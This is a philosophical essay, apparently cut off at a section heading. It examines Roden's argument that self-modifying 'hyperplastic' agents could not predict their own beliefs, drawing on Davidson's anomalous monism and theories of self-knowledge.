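# Self-knowledge and self-prediction in self-modifying agents, and their use of belief and desire concepts

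## What do belief and desire concepts do, and which agents might lose the use of them?

People explain and predict their own and one another's behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, a practice philosophers call folk psychology. It is an open question whether every intelligent agent would have a use for it. The hardest case is an agent that can directly change its own physical structure or program, whereas humans rely on learning, practice and persuasion to change themselves. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, the philosopher David Roden argues that a sufficiently thorough self-modifier could never work out what it would believe or want after a change. He concludes that the concepts of belief and desire would be useless to it, and that nobody else could understand it in those terms either. Judging this argument requires some idea of what the concepts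 do for the people who use them now, and of how beliefs might be related to brains.

### What the concepts are for

Suppose Ana wants to see her brother in hospital and believes that visiting ends at six. Her desire and her belief are propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content we can state with a that-clause, such as *that visiting ends at six*. The attitude and the content can vary separately, so Ana might fear or hope that visiting ends at six, or believe something else.

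A colleague who knows that Ana wants to see her brother, and knows what she believes about visiting hours, can predict that she will leave work by five. The prediction relies on a rough generalisation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* entry offers as typical of folk psychology: someone who wants a thing, and believes that a certain action is the best way to get it, will tend to do that action, barring certain conditions. The colleague doesn't need to know anything about Ana's brain. Ana uses the same concepts to predict her own behaviour. She expects to leave by five because she expects that she will still want to see her brother then, and that her beliefs about visiting hours will stay the same unless somebody tells her otherwise. If her manager later asks why she left, the same desire and beliefs explain it.

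Other uses look less like forecasting. If the manager objects, Ana can give her belief and desire as reasons, and the manager can argue with them, for example by pointing out that visiting ends at eight on Thursdays. It would be odd to argue with something that was only a cause of her behaviour. If she told her brother yesterday that she intended to come, that let him count on her and gave her a reason not to drift into staying late.

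Philosophers disagree about which of these jobs is primary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) entry, people who think folk psychology is a kind of theory usually think its main job is to predict and explain other people. Pluralists reply that people also use it to coordinate, justify and regulate what they do. Some go further and hold that its main job is to shape minds, through teaching, imitation and pressure to conform, and that this makes minds easier to predict. On this view, Ana is predictable partly because she has learned to be someone who turns up when she has said she will.

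The disagreement matters for Roden's argument. If prediction and explanation are the concepts' only purpose, an agent that can no longer predict or explain anything with them has no reason to keep them. If they also serve for giving reasons and making commitments, the agent might still have some use for them, though others could not rely much on a promise from an agent that may delete the intention overnight. More could be at stake, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* entry suggests that without the attitudes we would have no selves to call our own.

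### Dependence without a dictionary

Roden's argument requires beliefs to depend on the physical world without being readable from it. This dependence is called supervenience, and it means that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) entry gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. Her copy must have the same shapes and colours as the original, so shapes and colours supervene on the microphysical make-up of a canvas. Price does not supervene on it, because the forgery would sell for much less. Applied to minds, the claim is that Ana cannot change her mind about visiting hours unless something physical changes too.

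Not every physical change alters the mind. Ana can lose a few brain cells and still believe exactly what she did before. So an agent that knows only that it has altered its structure does not know whether it has altered any of its beliefs, let alone which ones.

Physicists reduced light when they identified it with a form of electromagnetic radiation, and a successful reduction of belief would likewise show what belief is in physical terms. Everybody agrees that reduction requires supervenience. But supervenience is not enough if reduction means that mental properties are identical with physical ones, that physical properties entail them, or that someone could know the connection by reasoning alone. A creature's body might settle everything about its mind without there being any rule for getting from a description of the body to a description of the mind, and anti-reductionists think minds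 are like this.

The distinction between types and tokens separates two claims about how mental states relate to physical ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, the telegram "love and love and love" contains two words if one counts types and five if one counts tokens. Type identity is the claim that a kind of mental state is a kind of physical state. In the philosophers' stock example, pain is the excitation of c-fibres, a class of nerve fibre. Token identity is the claim that each particular pain is some physical event, so Ana's toothache could be one sort of neural process and her brother's toothache another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* explains that type identity entails token identity but not the reverse, and that type identity, rather than token identity, makes the mental reducible to the physical.

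The difference between type and token identity has practical consequences for an agent about to edit itself. If the agent knew enough type identities, it could look up the belief that goes with a given piece of wiring, as if in a dictionary. If it knew only that token identity was true, it would know that each of its beliefs was some physical event inside it, but it couldn't look up which one.

Roden takes token identity without type identity from Donald Davidson, whose "anomalous monism" holds that every mental event is a physical event but that no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. Roden's later papers rely less on Davidson. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden 2018) calls it a modest assumption that mental life depends on the body's physical state without being reducible to it or inferable from it. The dependence, known as supervenience, is widely accepted, but the claim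 that nobody could infer the mental from the physical is much more contentious, and Roden's argument depends mainly on it. In a still later chapter, *Nietzschean Hyperagents*, Roden adds that he can do without materialism, so long as the organisation of bodies determines what kinds of minds there are.

### The hyperplastic agent

Roden calls an agent hyperplastic if it can alter every part of its physical make-up or functional organisation, as finely as it likes, and still be an agent afterwards with the same power to alter itself. An agent is not hyperplastic if it can swap whole components but not change what is inside them, if it has a protected core, or if altering itself leaves it unable to do so again.

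He gives the example of an agent for whom the taste of milk brings back unpleasant memories. A "merely plastic" agent, meaning one like us, might need hours of cognitive behavioural therapy to get rid of them. A hyperplastic agent finds the neuronal ensembles and pathways involved and makes one direct edit so that the memory of milk no longer sets them off.

Both agents end up with altered brains; if supervenience holds, they must. But the therapist works by way of talk, attention and repeated experience, which are things that folk psychology can describe, and the changes in the brain follow. The hyperplastic agent works on the brain, and the change of mind follows. Roden extends this to every state that carries information or value, so a political conviction or a lifelong ambition is as open to editing as a bad association with milk. (He uses "brain" loosely, for whatever systems handle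 perception, thought and the control of behaviour. It need not be a biological organ.)

To cut the right link in the milk example, the agent must already know which ensembles go with which memories, and Roden goes on to say that it could not rely on this kind of knowledge. But he also allows that rough correlations between structure and psychology might hold in one phase of the agent's existence and fail in another, after the agent has rebuilt itself differently. The milk case is perhaps best read as an edit made early in the agent's existence.

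In *Nietzschean Hyperagents*, Roden renames this kind of agent a "hyperagent" and describes it in more detail. A hyperagent has an excellent self-model, a map of the functional or physical substrate it runs on, which it can use to pick out components and modify them. It can alter every feature that makes it an agent in this way. The map shows structure, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it also shows beliefs.

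Roden describes hyperplasticity as an ideal limit and concedes that significant hyperplasticity may not be possible in worlds like ours. He is interested in whether an agent could approach that limit. An agent that could finely edit half of itself would fall somewhere in the wide range between Ana and the limit.

The idea came from speculation about robots. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that goal-seeking artificial systems will have drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves. In his talk on the subject, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he called self-modification a very sensitive action, since accidentally changing the system's goals could ruin its whole future as judged by its current goals. Roden's purpose was different. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) had defended the claim that descendants of present-day humans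 could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration, and he counted artificial intelligences and uploaded minds among the possible descendants. Some philosophers hold that any true agent would have to be a person, answerable to reasons and to the norms of a community. Roden offers the hyperplastic agent as a possible exception, since it would be at least as capable as we are of looking after itself but would not be a person in our sense.

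### Foreseeing, knowing and being read

An agent that cannot predict its future beliefs may still have beliefs that it or others can identify later. Suppose an agent believes that Lima is the capital of Peru (Roden's example) and is about to rewire a large part of itself, but cannot infer from the plan of the new wiring whether it will still believe this afterwards. Once the rewiring is over, it may be able to tell what it believes about Peru. Even if it cannot, an observer who watches it answer questions and book flights may be able to tell.

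In ordinary life, people can have some of these abilities without the others. On the first morning of a trial, a juror cannot predict what she will believe about the defendant at the end. When the trial ends, she will know what she believes, and so will anyone she honestly tells. The concept of belief is still useful to her even though she could not make the prediction.

The hyperplastic agent is less able than the juror to predict its beliefs, since she can at least assume that evidence will determine what she comes to believe. In Roden's account, merely plastic agents rely on something like the rule that they will keep a belief until they find evidence against it, but a hyperplastic agent cannot rely on this because an edit might remove the belief however good the evidence for it was. This problem concerns only foresight, and does not show that the agent would be ignorant of its beliefs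 once it had them.

Roden moves between the questions rather quickly. In the 2018 paper he starts from the premise that a hyperplastic agent could never tell from the physical or functional consequences of an intervention what it would believe or want. He infers that it would have no use for the concepts of belief, intention and desire. In the earlier paper he says that folk psychology would not help these agents predict each other "for the same reason", and that humans who met them could not interpret them either. The reason cannot be quite the same, because Ana's colleague predicted her without any premise about her brain. Being unable to infer her beliefs from facts about her brain would not have stopped him, but he would have had reason to doubt his prediction if Ana might have rewritten herself since lunch.

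### Useless or unreal

There are also two ways to lose a concept. One is theoretical elimination, in which people conclude that the thing the concept refers to never existed. People used to explain bizarre behaviour by demons, for example, but stopped believing in them because nothing in modern accounts of mental disorder corresponds to a demon. Eliminative materialists such as Paul Churchland expect the same to happen to beliefs. They think folk psychology is a bad theory, and that a better science of the brain will replace it and show that nobody ever believed anything.

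Roden argues for instrumental elimination, in which hyperplastic agents would drop belief and desire concepts because the concepts would not help them predict or understand anything, even if they help humans. His argument starts from an agent of which some psychological descriptions are true, then considers what happens when an edit makes them false. He does not claim that folk psychology is logically or ontologically flawed, and such an agent could have beliefs but no use for the concept of belief. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden had imagined our descendants losing beliefs themselves. They would share a rich, non-linguistic medium of thought, stop needing language, and lose with it the capacity for propositional attitudes.

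The concept of a weed is a fair comparison for belief and desire concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would be wrong to say there are no weeds, but that the category is subjective and cuts across the natural kinds of plant, so it does not belong in botany. The comparison breaks down in one respect, because a botanist who does without the word at work can still use it in the garden, while Roden's agents would have no other setting in which to use belief and desire concepts.

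Whether an agent can have beliefs that are useless for predicting it depends on what one thinks beliefs are. Daniel Dennett treats folk psychology as a quick and dirty way of predicting complicated systems, and takes beliefs to be about as real as centres of gravity. On his view, their practical usefulness is the only reason to take them seriously, so if talk of an agent's beliefs helps nobody predict it, it is hard to see what could make that talk true. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states with causal powers can consistently say that the agent has beliefs but that they are no use to anyone as a guide to what it will do.

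Churchland attacks folk psychology because he thinks neuroscience will do better. Roden accepts its defenders' main point, that physical science can neither absorb folk psychology nor show it to be false, but he uses it to reach a conclusion they may not welcome. If psychology cannot be derived from physics, it cannot be read off a wiring plan either, so an agent that manages itself using wiring plans will have to describe itself in other terms.

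## Why might a self-modifying agent be unable to infer what it will believe?

In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015), Roden builds on Davidson's anomalous monism, and a good deal depends on exactly what Davidson ruled out.

### Davidson's three principles

Davidson, in *Mental Events*, starts from three principles that he accepts and that seem to contradict one another.

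1. At least some mental events cause physical events or are effects of them.
2. Whenever one event causes another, the two fall under a strict law.
3. There are no strict laws by which anyone could predict or explain mental events.

A strict law's conditions account for everything that could prevent the effect, so if they are met, the effect can fail to occur only by chance. If causes need strict laws, a problem arises whenever a belief causes something. Suppose Ana's belief that visiting ends at six causes her to get up from her desk at five. A strict law would have to cover this, and it would seemingly be a law about beliefs and bodily movements, but Davidson denies that any such strict laws exist.

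Davidson resolves this by separating events from our descriptions of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* entry gives the example of a bomb that destroys a bridge, where the explosion is also the most newsworthy event of the day. The most newsworthy event of the day caused the collapse, but no law of engineering mentions newsworthiness, so explaining the collapse requires a different description of the same event. He thinks mental descriptions are like this. Ana's belief caused her to get up, and a strict law covers the two events, but the law describes them in the vocabulary of physics.

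If a mental event causes something physical, it falls under a strict law. That law can't use mental terms, and Davidson thinks only physics could provide the closed system of concepts needed to state strict laws. So the event must have a physical description, which for Davidson is enough to make it a physical event. This is the "monism" in anomalous monism, and "anomalous" refers to the lack of strict laws in mental terms. Earlier identity theorists generally thought they needed laws connecting types of mental state with types of brain state before they could identify any particular belief with a brain event, whereas Davidson uses the absence of such laws to argue for the identity.

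Near the end of the essay, Davidson writes that even if somebody knew the entire physical history of the world, it would not follow that they could predict or explain a single mental event under its mental description. The remark could almost be about Roden's agent, but Davidson means only that physical knowledge doesn't by itself provide psychological knowledge. He doesn't say that a person who also had a good record of which physical events had accompanied which beliefs would be equally unable to predict or explain mental events, and an agent about to edit itself might well have such a record.

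### Why beliefs escape strict laws

Davidson observes that beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only with the help of further beliefs and desires, with no obvious end to the list. He calls this the holism of the mental. For example, someone who believes there is life on Mars might say "yes" when asked, but this shows what he believes only if he understands English, took the sounds as a question, and meant to answer. Each repair to a purely behavioural definition of the belief therefore brings in another mental condition.

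We can't assign beliefs to people one at a time, so we look for an overall pattern that makes the person reasonably consistent, mostly right about the world, and in pursuit of things worth wanting. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, though Davidson insists that it isn't generosity. If someone's attitudes formed no intelligible pattern, there would be nothing definite for their beliefs to be about, so they would not even have false beliefs.

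Suppose Ana's colleague sees her leave at five and concludes that she thinks visiting hours end at six. A week later he learns that she knew they ended at eight and left early to avoid the manager. He then revises his account of what she believed when she left, because the new account makes better sense of her as a whole. Nothing he has learned would give him a reason to revise a scan of her brain taken at the same moment. Attributions of belief must meet standards of rationality that have no counterpart in physics, and Davidson concludes from this that no strict law can connect beliefs to physical states.

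He compares this with length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we would suspect the measurement or decide that the rods had bent, because without the rule there would be no such thing as length. The concept of belief depends on rationality in a similar way, but unlike length, it does not belong to the family of concepts used in physics.

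Davidson says that nothing he can offer for this argument deserves to be called a proof, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds gaps in every attempt to tighten it. Holism isn't enough to rule out strict laws, since all systems of measurement are holistic, as Davidson later acknowledged. William Child points to the enormous amount of context needed to explain an action, but the conditions under which a struck match will light are also enormously complicated, and nobody infers from this that no strict law governs matches.

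Jaegwon Kim's reconstruction is more ambitious. Someone who believes one thing, and believes that it entails another, ought to believe the other, and we would hardly say she held the first two beliefs if she lacked the third. Kim takes this connection to be necessary. If strict laws tied each belief to a brain state, a law about brain states would explain why the third belief goes with the other two. But laws of nature could have been different, so the rational connection would then be contingent. The weakness is that Kim relies on strict laws of rational psychology, which Davidson also rejects.

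John McDowell argues that nobody can write down everything that rationality requires. He may be right, but his claim is about what people ought to think, so it doesn't show whether an agent about to modify itself can predict what it will think.

So it is plausible but unproven that there are no strict psychophysical laws. Roden openly assumes this, or at least that someone could repair Davidson's argument for it.

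### Roden's argument, step by step

With Davidson's view in place, the argument of the 2015 paper runs roughly as follows.

1. Every event with a psychological description is identical with some physical event. For any belief the agent has, there are therefore physical edits that would leave it without that belief.
2. There are no strict laws connecting physical descriptions with psychological ones.
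3. The agent does not edit itself at random. At any time it has an "Agenda", which lists what its edits should achieve.
4. An item on the Agenda is useful only if the agent can reliably infer, from the physical description of a proposed edit, whether the result would satisfy that item.
5. The agent cannot reliably infer the psychological results of its edits. It has no laws to go by, and rough generalisations from past edits won't help, because its design keeps changing.
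6. So the Agenda cannot contain psychological items.
7. Nor can the agent assume that it will keep a belief until it finds evidence against it, since an edit might remove the belief however good the evidence was.
8. So the concepts of belief and desire are useless to the agent, both for planning its edits and for predicting itself.

The Agenda always has at least two entries: the agent should survive the edit, and it should still be able to edit itself afterwards. The rest are whatever other goals the agent has. On Roden's account, the Agenda could include "halve the delay between these two modules" but not "stop being afraid of heights", because the agent can work out from a wiring plan whether an edit would achieve the first but not the second. Such an agent would have desires, all about its structure, but would never describe them as desires.

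Roden doesn't say outright that the agent must derive the result of an edit before making it, but his argument from the absence of laws to the restriction on the Agenda depends on this requirement. The requirement is strong, since people take up running to become more cheerful even though they can't derive that effect beforehand.

The argument also combines two different tasks. Designing an edit that will produce a given belief or remove a given fear is harder than predicting that a belief will survive an edit made for some other purpose. No pharmacologist could design a pill that would make people believe that Lima is the capital of Peru, but everybody knows that they can take an aspirin without forgetting it. Most everyday self-prediction is of this second, easier kind. Ana assumes, without calculating, that nothing will stop her wanting to see her brother this evening. An agent that was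 very bad at designing its own beliefs might still be good at predicting which of them it would keep.

Roden has since restated the argument twice, and the changes in wording matter. In the 2018 article he drops Davidson and the Agenda and instead assumes that nobody can infer mental life from physical facts. This version is very short, and its premise contains most of its conclusion. Roden calls its purpose "salutary not demonstrative", meaning that it is meant to suggest that our ideas about agency may be too parochial to apply to agents very different from us.

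In the 2025 chapter *Nietzschean Hyperagents*, Roden writes that if anti-reductionism is true, there are no robust psychophysical laws or correlations. A self-modifying agent could then not reliably predict its psychological states after an edit, and if it could change enough of its structure, its psychological future would be radically uncertain. It could never rule out losing a core belief or desire on the grounds that the belief was true, or that the desire was rational or central to its ethics. Roden infers that the agent would be "arational" and could not think of itself as responding to reasons at all.

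The word "correlations" is important here. If there were no robust correlations between physical and mental states, reliable inference would be impossible and Roden would not need a further argument about changing designs. But anti-reductionism doesn't imply that there are none. For example, there is a fairly robust correlation between blood alcohol and the belief that one is fit to drive, and Davidson could consistently accept it. The 2015 version is the better one to test because its premise is easier to believe and the gap between its premise and conclusion is larger.

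### Can there be reliable inference without strict laws?

Davidson writes that if events of a certain mental sort have usually accompanied events of a certain physical sort, this is often a good reason to expect the same in other cases, roughly in proportion. He thought that most practical knowledge, and most science, consists of generalisations that we could make exact only by moving to a different vocabulary. In later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explicitly accepted laws about the mental that carry the qualification "other things being equal", but he denied that anyone could replace that qualification with a complete list of the other things.

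Reliable inference probably does not need strict laws. The Encyclopedia reports a complaint against Davidson that nobody seems to know any strict predictive laws, even in the sciences. If the complaint is fair, doctors, sailors and bridge-builders have all made reliable predictions without them. So the absence of strict psychophysical laws cannot by itself prevent an agent from foreseeing its beliefs.

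Roden anticipates this and replies that rough correlations cannot guide a "protean" agent, since they may fail once it has rebuilt itself. In the 2025 chapter he quotes the novelist and philosopher R. Scott Bakker, who makes a similar point, though in a discussion of how people recognise minds in general. Bakker argues that our quick methods for making sense of minds depend on the systems we apply them to staying stable. When those systems change, the methods still seem to fit but no longer work.

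This reply is partly right. Suppose the agent has found that activity in a certain cluster of components goes along with beliefs about geography. It then rebuilds itself, removing the cluster or connecting it to different things. The old correlation gives no information about the new design. Physical laws don't have this problem, since they apply to every design the agent could adopt, so the agent can still predict voltages and delays when it no longer knows what any of them mean. Davidson's view provides some support. He allows that somebody could, in principle, compile a long list of physical conditions that happened to match every past instance of a given belief, but such a list gives no guidance about a case that isn't on it.

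The difficulty is that the reply depends on how far the new design is from the old one, and the definition of a hyperplastic agent doesn't settle that. An agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes can make arbitrarily small ones. It could alter a thousandth of itself, find out what it now believes, update its table of correlations, and only then go on. It would never rely on a correlation learned in a very different phase of its existence. Roden could answer that a physically small change may have large mental effects, and without laws nothing guarantees otherwise. That's true, and some small brain injuries in humans are devastating. But the agent can keep count of how often its small changes have had large effects, and slow down if the number starts to rise. (All this assumes that it can find out what it believes once the change is over.)

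Davidson's theory also contains a generalisation that should hold for every design, which is that nothing has beliefs unless most of them are true and fit together. An agent that knows this can predict that its successor, if it has beliefs and access to an atlas, will probably believe that Peru is in South America. Such predictions are limited, because a believer whose beliefs are mostly true can still be wrong about any particular thing, and the agent can't infer from the principle whether its successor will have beliefs at all. The generalisation is still a difficulty for Roden, because the rationality that Davidson uses to rule out strict laws also makes believers roughly predictable without them.

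### How likely is it that an edit removes a belief?

Roden's agent can never rule out that an edit will remove a given belief, but people can't rule out losing a belief either. Davidson held that there are no strict laws of pure psychology because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physical events such as bodily injury can always interfere. A blow to the head could remove Ana's belief about visiting hours, however good her evidence for it, but she still uses the concept of belief because such blows are rare.

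The size of the risk therefore matters. As an invented example, with numbers that are not Roden's and describe no real system, suppose that each edit independently has the same probability *p* of removing a certain belief, and that the belief never returns once removed. The probability that it survives *n* edits is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance that one edit removes the belief | Survives 1 edit | Survives 100 edits | Survives 1,000 edits |
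|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |

No row of the table involves a strict law. In the top row, the agent can count on keeping its belief for longer than most people can count on keeping theirs. In the middle row, it should expect to have the belief after the next edit but not after the next thousand. In the bottom row, the belief will almost certainly be gone after a thousand edits, although an agent that makes one edit a day will very likely still have it tomorrow.

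So Roden's conclusion holds only if the risk per edit is high, there are a great many edits, or the agent cannot estimate the risk. The last condition probably suits his argument best, and even a long record of keeping the belief would not rule it out. If the agent has kept the belief through a thousand edits, that record is still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk as high as about 0.003 per edit. At that rate, the belief would have only a one in twenty chance of surviving another thousand. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the risk stays the same as the design changes, and Roden says the agent can't assume that.

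Even so, the same record is good evidence about the next ten edits. If each edit has a 0.003 risk of removing the belief, the belief has about a 0.97 probability of surviving all ten. The agent's predictions become less reliable as it plans more and larger changes. A concept that supports good predictions over ten edits but poor ones over a thousand is still useful, unless the agent makes a thousand edits within a few hours.

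### Backups, copies and leaving things alone

Other writers have so far done little to test this part of Roden's work. John Danaher's sympathetic post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies introduces Roden's book *Posthuman Life* by explaining what people mean by humanism, transhumanism and posthumanism, but does not discuss hyperplastic agents. Roden treats Bakker as an ally. The objections that follow are therefore moves that seem open to an agent in this position, rather than a published critic's arguments, and are presented with answers that Roden might give.

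An agent could predict its beliefs after some self-modifications by keeping a backup. Suppose it records its complete physical state on Monday, rewires itself on Tuesday, and restores Monday's state on Wednesday. If there can be no mental difference without a physical difference, then on Wednesday it will believe whatever it believed on Monday. The agent can infer this without knowing which part of it carries the belief about Lima and without using any psychophysical law. This is a counterexample to Roden's claim that no reliable inferences lead from future physical form to future psychology, and it relies only on the supervenience that he accepts.

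Many philosophers, including Davidson, are externalists about content, who think that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's surroundings and history. On this view, restoring an agent from a backup may not restore exactly the same beliefs, because the backup restores only the agent's physical state. An agent restored in another city may have the thought "it is raining here" in exactly the same physical form as before, but the thought is now about a different place. This will hardly matter for most beliefs. For example, the restored agent's belief about Lima is still about Lima, because the stored record connects it to the occasion when the agent learned about the city.

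Supervenience guarantees the same beliefs only for an exact physical duplicate, and in practice restorations are approximate. Anyone who assumes that the remaining differences don't matter is relying on a rough psychophysical generalisation of the kind Roden distrusts. But this generalisation is about the agent's old design, and by Roden's own account such generalisations may be reliable there.

A backup lets an agent undo a change whose effects it dislikes, provided that the agent still wants to undo it after the change, or that something outside the agent is set up to restore the backup. But the agent cannot use the backup to infer what it would believe under a design it has never tried.

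To find that out, the agent could make a copy of itself, apply the proposed edit to the copy, and ask whether it still thinks that Lima is the capital of Peru or still wants to sail round the world. If the copy is accurate and the circumstances are similar enough, supervenience again allows the agent to expect the same result in its own case. The agent would be relying on the copy's answers rather than deriving its future beliefs from the wiring plan.

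With this method the Agenda could contain psychological items after all. The agent might want to lose its fear of heights without knowing how fear depends on structure. It could edit fifty copies of itself in different ways, take each up a tower, and adopt the edit that worked best. Long before genes were known, breeders produced docile cattle and excitable terriers in much the same way, choosing animals by temperament without being able to infer it from anything inside them. The method avoids the numbered argument's requirement that the agent derive the result of an edit from its physical description.

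Roden would presumably ask how the agent could understand the copy's answers. If the edit has changed what the copy means by "Lima", or whether it means anything, then a confident "yes" shows very little. This problem is serious for drastic edits but small for modest ones, after which the copy will go on speaking and acting much as the agent does. Testing also takes time, and an hour of questions is good evidence about the first hour but weaker evidence about what the copy would think after a year. Testing might also be a bad thing to do to the copy, which would presumably have as much interest in its own future as the original has.

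An agent that can delete any of its beliefs need not delete any of them, and between edits its beliefs may be as stable as Ana's. Similarly, a man with a box of matches could burn his house down any evening, but he still expects to sleep there because he doesn't intend to burn it down. Roden's definition concerns what the agent *can* change, but his argument about prediction needs a claim about what it *does* change and how often. His later phrase about a "sufficiently wide scope" for modification doesn't supply this claim, because an agent that can change many things may still change them rarely. Omohundro's warning about accidental changes to a system's goals gives reason to think that a sensible agent would edit itself sparingly.

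Such restraint protects a belief from deliberate deletion but not from side effects. Davidson's holism supports Roden here, because if the content of each belief depends on its place among the others, editing the agent's beliefs about Spanish colonial history might unintentionally change its belief about Lima. The agent's prediction that it will hold back also relies on its intention to hold back, which an edit elsewhere could remove. Roden's agent might therefore have some reason to worry about side effects, though how much again depends on the risk per edit.

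### What if functionalism or reductionism is true?

Roden's argument so far has assumed that there are no psychophysical laws. Many philosophers would reject that premise, which raises the question of how much of the argument would fail if they were right.

Functionalists hold that a state is the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru because of its role: what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what behaviour it leads to. Neurons or silicon could fill this role, so functionalists need not identify the belief with any type of physical state, and in that sense they reject reduction. Yet functionalism would give Roden's agent the inference that he thinks it must lack. If the agent had a correct account of the role, as well as the self-model that Roden grants it, it could examine the plan for any new design and work out whether some state in it would fill that role.

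This shows that a mental state could be irreducible, meaning not identical with any type of physical state, and still be inferable from a sufficiently complete description of how the whole system works. Roden appears to recognize this problem, since his 2018 article says that the agent could not infer what it would believe from the physical *or functional* consequences of an edit. That addresses the problem, but it requires a form of anti-reductionism that many people who call themselves anti-reductionists don't hold.

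A functionalist agent would still find it hard to infer what it would believe after modifying itself. Nobody has fully specified the functional role of even one ordinary belief, and if holists are right, the specification would have to mention many other beliefs and desires. Working out whether a new design contained a state with that role might take as much computation as building and running the design. The agent's ignorance would then come from limited computation, and it could reduce that ignorance by computing more.

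Type identity seems a bigger problem for Roden, because it would provide the dictionary from wiring to beliefs that his agent is supposed to lack. But each basic design might have its own dictionary, if a given belief is one type of state in creatures built like us and another type in creatures built differently. An agent could then look up its future beliefs as long as it kept the same basic design, but if it moved to a new one, it would have to compile a new dictionary by observation. Roden's point about protean agents therefore largely survives this limited form of reductionism, which suggests that it never depended much on Davidson. It requires only that the facts linking structure to belief vary from one design to another, and that the agent has no general theory of how they vary.

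Roden mentions reductionists who would challenge the premise on other grounds, such as John Bickle, who defends a form of reduction that does not require laws connecting the terms of one theory with those of another. Roden also grants that physical theories may need outside vocabulary to describe the situations they apply to, just as psychology does. He sets both possibilities aside for the sake of argument. But if physics and psychology are alike in this respect, it is less clear why the agent should trust its engineering knowledge across a redesign and distrust everything it has learned about its own mind. Engineers also rely on rules of thumb that worked for the last model, and they build a prototype when they aren't sure the rules still hold.

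## Could the agent know its beliefs after the change, and would it still need the concepts?

Suppose the agent gives up trying to predict from its wiring plan whether it will still believe that Lima is the capital of Peru, and makes the edit anyway. It may still be able to find out afterwards what it believes, since people often know what they believe without having been able to predict it. This ability matters because an agent that edits itself in small steps to get around Roden's argument has to check its beliefs after each step.

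### Thinking about Peru

Gareth Evans pointed out that to answer whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he has to attend to the same things as he would to answer whether there will be one. *Eyes Directed Outwards*, by Conlan, Merlo and Wright, quotes the passage, in which Evans describes his eyes as directed outward, upon the world. He thinks about armies and treaties, and his answer about the war gives him his answer about his belief. Philosophers call this transparency, because one looks through the belief to what it is about. Richard Moran, Alex Byrne and several others have built theories of self-knowledge on the idea, though according to the Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), Evans himself did very little to explain why the answers count as knowledge.

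Byrne tries to explain it in his half of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). He treats the method as an inference from the single premise *p* to the conclusion *I believe that p*. This is a very poor argument, since a fact about Peru is hardly evidence about anyone's mind. But nobody can infer something from a premise without believing the premise, so anyone who makes the inference reaches a true conclusion. The method works even for unfounded beliefs. A man who believes he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller told him so can still know that he believes it. Byrne admits this doesn't prove that the method gives knowledge, but he thinks people ordinarily use it to find out what they believe, and that the objections to it fail.

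Moran denies that any inference takes place. Cassam (2011), in *Knowing What You Believe*, thinks there is an inference, and that self-knowledge of this kind is therefore less immediate than it seems. The dispute makes little difference to Roden's agent, because none of these accounts requires it to infer anything from its physical state. After the edit, the agent can proceed as follows.

1. It asks itself whether Lima is the capital of Peru.
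2. It consults what it has stored about Peru and concludes that Lima is the capital.
3. It concludes that it believes that Lima is the capital.

If the edit had instead left the agent believing that the capital is Cuzco, it could find that out in the same way. The method would work even if the edit changed what the agent means by "Lima", because the meaning would change in the same way in the second and third steps. The agent would be right about what it now believes, though it would be mistaken if it took this to be what it believed before the edit.

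The second step needs care because, as Gertler (2011) argues in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, the method can create a belief instead of revealing one, much as people could answer "are your toes wiggling?" by trying to wiggle them. If the agent looked Peru up in an atlas, it would end up believing that Lima is the capital whatever the edit had done. To find out what the edit did, it must rely only on information it already has. Gertler thinks this restriction makes the method less outward-looking than its defenders claim. That is a problem for them, but the agent can still use the method as long as it doesn't look up the answer.

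Byrne also notes in a footnote that inference takes time, so a belief could in principle disappear before the thinker reaches the conclusion. He reasonably ignores this for humans, but an agent that edited itself thousands of times a second would have to account for it.

### Noticing a change of mind

Knowing what one believes now is different from knowing that one's beliefs have changed. Byrne discusses André Gallois's example of a creationist who comes to accept evolution, but who can learn about his own beliefs only from his behaviour, as he learns about other people's from theirs. Gallois argues that the man would have a deeply irrational view of the world, because he would remember his old belief as the fact that yesterday life was six thousand years old. Byrne replies that the man would simply have the new belief. If he had no evidence that he ever held the old one, he would change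 his mind without realising it.

An edit could easily leave the agent in the same position, and a log would help. Before each edit, the agent writes down its answers to questions about Peru, then answers them again afterwards and compares. It can't list everything it believes, but it can take a sample. For example, if it checks 500 randomly chosen beliefs from a long list and finds them all unchanged, it can be 95 per cent confident that the edit altered fewer than about 0.6 per cent of the beliefs on the list. Roden's case is strongest if the agent has no way to estimate the risk that an edit will remove a belief, and a log lets it begin to estimate that risk.

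The log also gives the agent a use for the concept of belief. Suppose the log records Lima as the capital of Peru, but the agent now thinks the capital is Cuzco. The agent could suppose that somebody made a mistake in the log, or that Peru moved its capital, without using the concept of belief. But it needs the concept to consider that the edit changed its belief. An agent whose beliefs can change without new evidence seems to need to consider this more often than people do.

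Roden might answer that the agent could say the same thing in structural terms, as a mismatch between the archive and records elsewhere in its body. But to decide which to trust, the agent would have to treat the records as true or false, as better or worse supported, and as guiding what it does, which would make them very close to beliefs.

### Interpreting oneself

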